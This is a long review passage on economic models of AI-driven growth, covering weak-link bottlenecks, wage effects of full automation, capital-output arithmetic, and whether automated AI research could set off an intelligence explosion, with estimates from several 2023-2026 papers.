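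The outcome depends on five requirements that are not independent. AI that could automate most of the economy quickly could probably automate much research too. The chance of meeting all five is therefore higher than the product of their individual chances, which would be 17 percent (0.7⁵) if each were 70 percent.

A short burst of growth also doesn't need all five conditions on Moll and Imas's list. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without robots or much faster research. The list works better as a set of conditions for sustained double-digit growth.

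They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. They first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Their baseline would roughly double income in that time, whereas growth of 16.6 percent would make the country ten times as rich, and a hundred times as rich after 30 years. This method guards against careless use of large growth rates, but it relies on readers' sense of what is plausible, which comes from an economy without AI. Their baseline is well above the 3.3 percent that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2030 if AI progressed rapidly.

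Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that growth would reach this threshold, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho.

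At those odds, each side breaks even on average if the probability is 20 percent. Moll's stake therefore shows that he thinks the probability is below 20 percent, but not how far below. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with him but calls the disagreement genuine.

The bet tests only part of what Moll and Imas argue. If the economy grew 12 percent a year from 2030, Moll would win the bet even though the essay would be wrong. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth per person would almost exactly equal the 15 percent threshold.

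### Whether past automation is a good guide

Most objections to the weak-link view concern its use of history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and doubts that parameters estimated from more than 40 years of data will stay the same. For example, AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make research more productive than the model allows.

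The same doubt applies to σ. With σ at 0.75 instead of 0.3, an unlimited supply of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP would multiply output by 3.4 instead of 1.2, even if the displaced workers stayed idle. Nobody can yet measure σ for an economy full of AI. But σ would be higher only if customers were more willing to accept what AI makes in place of what it cannot make, such as legal advice in place of a repaired roof, and better AI would not obviously make them more willing.

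Coey also argues that inventors will concentrate on whatever limits output, because that is most profitable. In the model, new ideas instead improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Inventors have always had this incentive, so the historical rate of automation already includes some of its effect. But the incentive grows as AI makes other things cheap and the remaining human tasks take up more of total spending. So the objection is strongest late in the process, when weak links matter most.

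Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within any task. The result depends on how good the machines are at the last tasks, whether the modeller calls them machines or digital workers.

His point about cooperation between people and machines is more serious. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so AI never helps people with the tasks they still do. If AI made people 2 percent better at those tasks each year instead of 0.5 percent, long-run growth would be 2 percent even if some tasks always needed a person.

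Coey was responding to the January draft, in which output was only 4 percent above its previous path by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's March version includes a second simulation, based on the computer industry, which partly addresses the complaint that they had ruled out a break with the past.

### How much faster automation would have to be

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects automation far sooner. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of tasks. Bayesian Investor predicts robots as capable as a typical worker by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

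Jones and Tonetti's accounting roughly implies that, if labour's share of income stays steady, output per worker grows at about 1.43 times the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks.

| Growth in output per worker | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for those tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 15% | 10.5% | 7 years |
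| 30% | 21% | 3 years |

Double-digit growth therefore requires automation at about four times its average pace since 1950. The computer industry, which automated faster than any other industry that Jones and Tonetti studied, did so at about 4 percent a year. A falling labour share would add to growth, so the required pace could be somewhat lower. A higher σ would also reduce it.

The evidence for such a large jump is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies partly on a chart by the research group METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes that the pattern will extend to robots. AI has improved fast enough at cognitive work to make four times the historical pace believable there. But it remains much weaker at physical work, so general-purpose robots by 2030 are a much bolder prediction.

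In Potlogea and Ho's GATE model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year once AI has automated just 50 to 70 percent of tasks. This result, like those in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, depends on AI automating tasks much faster than machines did in the past.

### Reorganising the economy around machines

The list of tasks can also change. Builders might never get a robot that can rewire an old house, but they could put up factory-made houses with wiring that machines can install. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in principle by treating a new method as a better way of doing an old task, as a tractor is for tilling soil. But they still estimate the pace from how fast firms found such methods in the past.

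Bayesian Investor goes further, arguing that tasks such as dementia care could stay human without limiting growth, because an expanding industrial empire would not need them. This is possible if most output goes into building more machines, but less convincing if output has to satisfy consumers. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes an economist's review explaining that economy-wide productivity growth drifts towards that of the slowest-improving product, because people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes cheaper. If one product improved 100 percent a year and another not at all, overall growth would eventually approach zero.

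Robots matter in this dispute because much of the work AI cannot yet do is physical. Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and find that output and wages level off even if AI expands without limit, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors. That result would no longer hold if robots could do the physical work, unless some other kind of work could not be automated. For this reason, the podcast's hosts and Marinescu discuss whether to rename the physical sector "non-automatable".

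If robots could do all the physical work too, limits such as energy and materials would replace human labour as the weak links. σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy held back everything else, so Bayesian Investor, who expects this shift, is mistaken in concluding that σ would then stop mattering. However, an economy can build more power stations much faster than it can raise more workers.

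Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AGI would set off an "industrial explosion" of this kind. In a note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, the blogger Vasco Grilo accepts that such an explosion is possible but thinks Binder's analyses provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks in production, and found that none decisively ruled it out.

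### Observations that would favour each side

The most direct evidence would be the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. If it stays around 2 percent a year, that would support Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, while 7 percent or more for several years would make double-digit growth plausible. Researchers could repeat the ChatGPT exercise every year with the same list of tasks, but they would need people to check a sample of the answers.

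Computers' share of income is easier to track. If it stayed near 3 percent or fell while AI spread, AI would be following the same pattern as earlier computers. A lasting rise well above the 4.3 percent peak would suggest that AI was taking over new work faster than its price was falling. A temporary rise would prove little, since a chip shortage would also raise the income of chip owners.

Prices and spending would help show which tasks hold output back. If the tasks that AI cannot do strongly limit output, households and firms should spend a growing share of their money on care, construction and other such work, and pay in those jobs should rise faster than elsewhere. If robots were easing that limit by taking on the work, its price would fall instead.

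Robots also offer the earliest test of Bayesian Investor's timetable. On that timetable, machines should be able to rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class more productively than people by about 2030, at least wherever the economy needs such work for growth. If they still cannot, the case for 30 percent growth by 2040 will be much weaker, even if AI can do every task that a person can do at a computer.

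The answer will take longer to show up in GDP. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year in the early 2030s would fit Moll and Imas's baseline and be far above the path in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation. Such growth would not rule out a later explosion, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's second simulation also passes through that range before rising further.

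## Modelling growth once machines can do all production work

As long as production needs people, adding machines brings diminishing returns. If capital receives 40 percent of income, doubling the number of machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a third (2^0.4 = 1.32), because there are now half as many workers per machine. But the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Eventually replacement uses up all of a country's investment, and growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

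Under full automation, machines are also the workforce. Doubling the capital stock then doubles output, and the extra output pays for yet more machines. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving, writes the resulting growth rate as:

growth = s × q − δ

Here, s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, q is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth 3.5 years of output, which makes q about 0.29. The table shows growth when δ is 5 percent.

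| Capital as a multiple of yearly output | Saving 20% | Saving 25% | Saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (q = 0.29) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 2 (q = 0.5) | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1 (q = 1) | 15% | 20% | 35% |

AGI alone therefore does not determine the growth rate. An economy in which machines do all production work could grow more slowly than today's or ten times as fast, depending on how cheaply and quickly machines can build more machines.

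The formula leaves out technological progress. Once machines do all production work, steady progress makes growth accelerate, because each improvement also speeds up the building of machines. If q improves by 1 percent a year and the economy saves 20 percent, then starting from today's capital-output ratio, growth is 1.7 percent at first, 3 percent after 20 years and 5.4 percent after 50.

Today's ratio is also a poor guide to q in an automated economy, because people still do most of the work alongside today's capital, whereas automated capital would have to include the machines that replace them. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of q for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines.

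### Korinek and Suh's path to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy reaches the point where machines can do all production work. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing advances, machines can do ever more complex tasks. New occupations combine existing small tasks rather than adding new ones. Writing prompts for AI, for example, combines tasks such as deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it.

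The outcome depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines reach that limit, and therefore AGI, on a definite date. Korinek and Suh do not claim to know which case is right. They note that the unlimited case could also describe a society that reserves some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

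Wages depend on whether machines or people are scarcer. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, with one machine replacing one worker in any automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine does, as long as:

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ)

Wages stay above what a machine earns only while each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has people. Once this condition fails, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and wages drop to that level. The timing does not depend on how well one task substitutes for another.

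Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 machines per worker and with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. If the number of machines never grew, wages would fall from the outset and reach their lowest level when machines could do 82 percent of tasks (4.6/5.6), well before AGI. By the paper's formulas, that level is about 36 percent of the starting wage. In this model, further automation raises wages only if investment in new machines keeps up with it.

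If task complexity has no limit, the outcome of this race depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. With Korinek and Suh's values, the results are:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

Up to 9 percent, faster automation raises wages. Beyond that, investment cannot keep pace, and above 18 percent wages collapse even though people never run out of tasks that only they can do. At 15 percent, output grows 18 percent a year but wages only 6 percent, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The paper's proposition gives a share of one here, which must be a slip because its own growth rates imply zero.)

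Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
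| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually 18 percent a year in both AGI scenarios. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages fall and then recover, because investment catches up and makes labour scarce again. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that AGI had arrived or that wages would stay low.

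### Where the 18 percent comes from

The 18 percent figure has become a benchmark for growth after AGI, and Latham-Proença uses it in his own calculator. He also shows what lies behind it. Korinek and Suh set q at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, and their households choose to save 56 percent of output:

0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18

If the same households saved 20 percent, the economy would not grow at all. The result therefore depends mostly on an assumption about how people respond to very high returns on capital. They might save more, or spend more because they expected to be rich. Latham-Proença says that 18 percent is not an empirical estimate. His calculator also covers partial automation, and gives growth of 12.1 percent if machines take over three quarters of the work people now do and 7.7 percent if they take over half. These figures interpolate between 2 and 18 percent, so they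 are no more reliable than the benchmark.

The size of the wage collapse is also uncertain. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that versions of the model that fit the past equally well can give different wages after full automation. The early rise in wages is a more robust result than the later fall. Korinek and Suh find that wages start growing again if AI also automates research. They also consider slowing automation in the baseline AGI scenario. From year 14, this would keep wages rising exponentially, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have produced.

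### What a machine worker would have to cost

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate q from the price of computing. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. Part of their case depends on automated research, but one argument requires only machines that can replace workers in production.

One calculation starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices it uses, equipment with the same computing power costs $15,000, which would be the price of a machine worker if AI software were as efficient as the brain. Output is assumed to depend on labour with a weight of 0.7 and on other capital with a weight of 0.3. With US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, growth exceeds 30 percent if the economy saves at least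 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for Western countries.

This threshold ignores depreciation. Rearranging their condition gives q = 0.3 × (150,000/cost)^0.7, and the table applies it with depreciation of 5 percent.

| Cost of a machine worker | Output per dollar of capital | Growth, saving 20% | Growth, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.50 | 25% | 55% |
| $30,000 | 0.93 | 14% | 32% |
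| $100,000 | 0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $161,000 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Today's capital-output ratio of 3.5 thus corresponds to a machine worker costing about $161,000.

The $15,000 figure is probably too low. It covers only computing, and a machine worker that could wire a house or lift a patient would also need a robot body. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for Epoch AI's model, later estimated half as much computing per dollar, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which raises the cost to about $30,000. *GATE* also assumes that computing equipment wears out at 30 percent a year. If machine workers wear out at that rate and other capital at 5 percent, growth falls from 25 to about 10 percent, with the cost still at $15,000 and saving at 20 percent.

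Firms would start building machine workers at a far higher price than fast growth would require. Trammell and Korinek show that building them is profitable once capital per worker is large enough relative to the machine's cost. With Erdil and Besiroglu's US figures, the break-even price is almost $1 million per machine. But at that price, an economy saving 20 percent could not even replace the machines that wore out. The price would have to fall by about 80 percent before building machines could sustain any growth by itself.

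### Slow investment, physical inputs and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu considered the objection that new machines take time to build, and found that even substantial delays reduce growth only slightly. A simple calculation suggests a larger effect. In a fast-growing economy, the equipment that arrives today was ordered in earlier years, when budgets were smaller. An average delay of two years would cut annual growth from 30 percent to 21 percent (the solution to g × (1 + 2g) = 0.30). Two years is realistic for chips. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip plants that took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

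Land, minerals and energy pose a different problem, because investment cannot create more of them. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which the owners of such a fixed resource receive 10 percent of income and technology does not improve. In the simulation, growth eventually stops and wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

Technological progress makes the outlook for growth much better. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If machines did everything else and resources kept a 5 percent share, the long-run growth rate would be the rate of technological progress divided by that share, so progress of 1 percent a year would give growth of 20 percent a year. But the economy might take a very long time to reach that rate. Starting from today's capital-output ratio, with a saving rate of 20 percent, it would grow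 about 5 percent a year after 50 years and 8 percent after a century.

Energy is unlikely to stop growth soon, though physical limits would prevent very fast growth from lasting for centuries. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 18 percent a year would bring it up to the full amount in about 50 years.

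Regulation could limit growth much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it could prevent explosive growth, but argue that this would generally require governments to cooperate over the long term and control many separate developers, while the cost of training AI keeps falling. Environmental damage is one reason governments might try. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because the increase in production would outweigh gains in efficiency. This is an argument against allowing such growth, and it doesn't show that machines could not produce it.

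Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate. They say many critics don't specify how low the limit on growth would be. Their own case has the same weakness, because the growth rate depends so heavily on the cost of a machine worker.

### What GATE adds

GATE replaces that single cost with a model of how AI develops. Spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing. Some of that computing trains more capable AI, which can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks already automated. The extra output pays for further investment. With σ at about 0.6, the tasks not yet automated hold back output until automation is complete.

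The model also makes rapid expansion expensive. For ordinary capital, adding an amount i to a stock K costs:

i + a × i²/(2K)

If a is 2 years, expanding the stock by 10 percent in a year costs 11 percent of its value, but expanding it by 50 percent costs 75 percent. Costs rise even more steeply for computing equipment, because chip production depends on specialised suppliers that are hard to scale up.

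Even so, growth takes off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, reports growth at 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way. In the default simulation, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried to make the model more realistic by adding three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
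- Investors think that automation may stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks never move to others.

Together, these obstacles slow growth while automation is partial, but growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had thought, and that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

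GATE strengthens Erdil and Besiroglu's case in one respect, because growth in the model stays fast even when investment costs are steep. But that growth relies on enormous investment. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, and the first two obstacles lower that share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why real investment is so much smaller. Investors may be spending too little, or they may know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

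GATE also leaves out the robots that computers would need to do physical work, which makes growth too fast, and technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model produces no wages, prices or interest rates that economists could compare with real data.

### Ordering the models by assumption

Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* helps explain why these models disagree by sorting them by how well machines replace people and whether natural resources limit production. The table covers cases where machines automate production but not research. It assumes that technology keeps improving and that the improvements make machines, rather than workers, more productive.

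| Assumption about production | Growth rate | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people well but not perfectly | Keeps rising | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Machines replace people perfectly | Keeps rising | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Machines can build machines, but consumer goods still need people | Keeps rising | Uncertain | Rise ever faster |
| Imperfect replacement, limited resources | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Uncertain |
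| Perfect replacement, limited resources | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios belong in the second row. Growth in those scenarios settles at 18 percent only because they hold technology fixed; otherwise it would keep rising. Erdil and Besiroglu's machine workers also belong in that row, and so does GATE once automation is complete, although it lets users add a limited resource.

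Growth accelerates or rises to a higher steady rate in every row, but the effect on wages varies far more. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investment catches up. If their skills differ even slightly, the existing population as a whole gains from specialising, though some occupations may lose. Limited resources can reverse that gain, because people and machines compete for the same land and energy.

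In the third row, machines can run the mines, factories and power stations that produce more machines, but care, teaching and other services still need people. If the stock of machines grows 20 percent a year and capital has a 40 percent weight in producing consumer goods, consumption grows 8 percent a year (0.4 × 20) and labour keeps 60 percent of the income from those goods. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in producing consumer goods is exactly 1. If it is lower, the remaining human work limits consumption, and growth in the stock of machines eventually adds little to it. If it is higher, labour's share falls to zero, as in the first two rows.

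## Testing whether automated research makes growth explode

The growth rates in the last section came from machines building more machines, while technology stood still or improved at a pace the modeller chose. If machines also do the research, that pace depends on them. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the idea depends on repeating this step, with the first AI building a second, the second a third, and so on. But progress would slow down if each machine, though better than the last, took longer to arrive. Growth theory has a simple equation for telling whether progress would speed up or slow down.

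### The ideas equation

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research input (roughly, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research input rises by 1 percent. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly repeat one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage by which progress slows when technology becomes 1 percent better, if research input stays the same.

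In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb took λ as 1 and estimated a β of about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, where the growth that each researcher produces has halved about every 13 years. For computer chips, they estimated only 0.2. The chip industry needs 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but that increase is small compared with how much chips have improved since then.

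When progress is steady, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or r. For the US economy, r is 1/3.1, or 0.32, so research input has to grow about 3 percent a year for technology to grow 1 percent.

### The threshold for AI that improves itself

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

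growth rate of technology = θ × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly.

With the economy-wide estimates, the exponent is 1 − 3.1 = −2.1, so each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to less than a quarter (2^−2.1 = 0.23). In such an economy, automating all research without adding hardware would not make growth explode.

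The estimates for AI software are higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns there. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, then estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

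The table applies the equation to these values, assuming that λ is 1 and that software efficiency initially triples each year (a growth rate of 1.1 in natural logarithms). Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9/((λ − β) × 1.1) years.

| Estimate | r | Pace of progress after technology doubles | Years until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | 0.23 times | Never |
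| AI software, lowest | 1.2 | 1.12 times | 4.9 |
| AI software, highest | 1.9 | 1.39 times | 1.7 |

Chan and colleagues, who include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that the tenfold speed-up would take about 1.5 years. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The simple equation gives a similar time only with the highest estimate of r, so they probably also assume a faster start.

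How far to trust these values of r is another matter. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research input. That misses ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since 2022. In logarithms, computing grew 1.3 a year, staff 0.85 and software efficiency 1.1. If computing has a weight of about two thirds:

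r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold. It leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at OpenAI, so the true value could be higher.

The pace of software progress is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold gain would raise the OpenAI-based estimate of r from 0.96 to 2.0. The ends of his range would give 0.6 and 3.4, so the data are consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown.

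### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

The feedback discussed so far runs only from software to software. Better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more machines to do research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and distinguished two kinds of singularity. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but income stays finite at every date. In a Type II singularity, income becomes infinite on a definite date. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

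A Type I singularity needs only machines that do all production work and technology that improves at a steady rate. Type II needs technology to speed up its own improvement, but people can still be doing part of the work. Let α be capital's weight in production and f its weight in research. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output, and with it the stock of machines, by 1/(1 − α) percent. That raises research input by f/(1 − α) percent. With λ at 1, growth explodes if this is larger than β:

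f / ((1 − α) × β) > 1

The table uses the economy-wide β of 3.1.

| Machines' weight in research | Machines' weight in production | Value | Does growth explode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% (today's) | 0.54 | No |
| 100% | 70% | 1.08 | Yes |
| 50% | 70% | 0.54 | No |
| 50% | 85% | 1.08 | Yes |

Fully automating research would not make growth explode if production still depended on people as much as it does now. For that to happen, machines would need a weight of about 68 percent in production. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review that automated research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it alone.

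The condition holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If it is lower, the remaining human tasks eventually limit growth. Growth also doesn't explode in every model where machines take over science. In Restrepo's model, it settles at a steady rate.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several kinds of research, where progress in one speeds up the others. If AI does all the research in both software and chips, for example, research input is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the quality of the chips, so it grows at the sum of their growth rates. The two values of r then add up. With r at 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined r of 1.1 would pass the threshold.

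Chip research has had a far higher return than that. The estimate of Bloom and his co-authors implies an r of 5 (1/0.2). But Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because better software can be used almost immediately, whereas a better chip can't be used until a factory can make it.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth explodes, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years when AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

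They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which contain a similar feedback loop between ideas and automation, growth barely rises for decades when automation continues at its historical pace. The two papers therefore differ less on theory than on how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

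### Bottlenecks in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, examines the obstacles. If people still have to do some research tasks, adding AI labour to the others has diminishing returns. The weak-link formula for production also applies to research. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour on tasks that make up 80 percent of research spending makes research five times as fast (1/(1 − 0.8)). Better AI can't speed it up further until it takes over more tasks.

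A fivefold increase in research input would still have a large effect. Suppose TFP would otherwise grow 1 percent a year, and β is 3.1. TFP growth jumps to 5 percent, then falls as ideas get harder to find, to about 2.4 percent after ten years and eventually back to 1 percent. TFP is 26 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 68 percent higher in the long run (5^(1/3.1) = 1.68).

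Much research also has to wait for physical processes. A crop takes a season to grow no matter how many AI scientists study it. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. AI research faces delays too, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid that wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

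The computing needed for experiments is a more immediate constraint. If software improves on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows but the chips available for their experiments do not. Ho and Whitfill give experimental computing a weight of two thirds in research, which cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, well below the threshold. Faster software progress could restore the explosion. If software improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the highest estimate would be 4.0 before the correction for computing and 1.3 after it.

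It is unclear whether researchers can make the same progress with less computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares spending on computing and on researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model produced opposite results. The answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

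Ho adds a reason to think the usual estimates of r are too high. Measured efficiency rose about 20,000-fold between an older type of language model and a modern one, though that figure extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Most of the gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing used in training. Companies were increasing that computing very quickly, so part of the gain that seems to come from research actually came from using more chips. Better training data probably explains much of the rest. Ho leans against an explosion but still gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

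Even a reliable estimate above 1 might not mean that growth would explode. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the ideas equation allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. In reality, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before making the next. How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing and combining their work, and those tools also have to improve.

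If the tools for coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, Trammell's model gives the usual result. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen, even with r above 1. An explosion on fixed inputs is still impossible in his model if r is below 1. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because each new copy starts with everything the others know, but that is a one-time gain. Nobody has yet measured how quickly the tools improve. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

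### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI's role in building AI grew quickly during 2026. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was writing over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months.

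These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. The two can differ because AI may have taken over the easiest work, and companies may be writing more code than they used to. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, its Claude Mythos Preview model chose a better next step in a research project than human researchers did 64 percent of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

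Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn such evidence into a test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Making software 2.7 times as efficient (one unit in natural logarithms) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
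3. For progress to accelerate, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by at least as much, which means about 15 percent for each point (1/6.5 = 0.15).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well below 15 percent.

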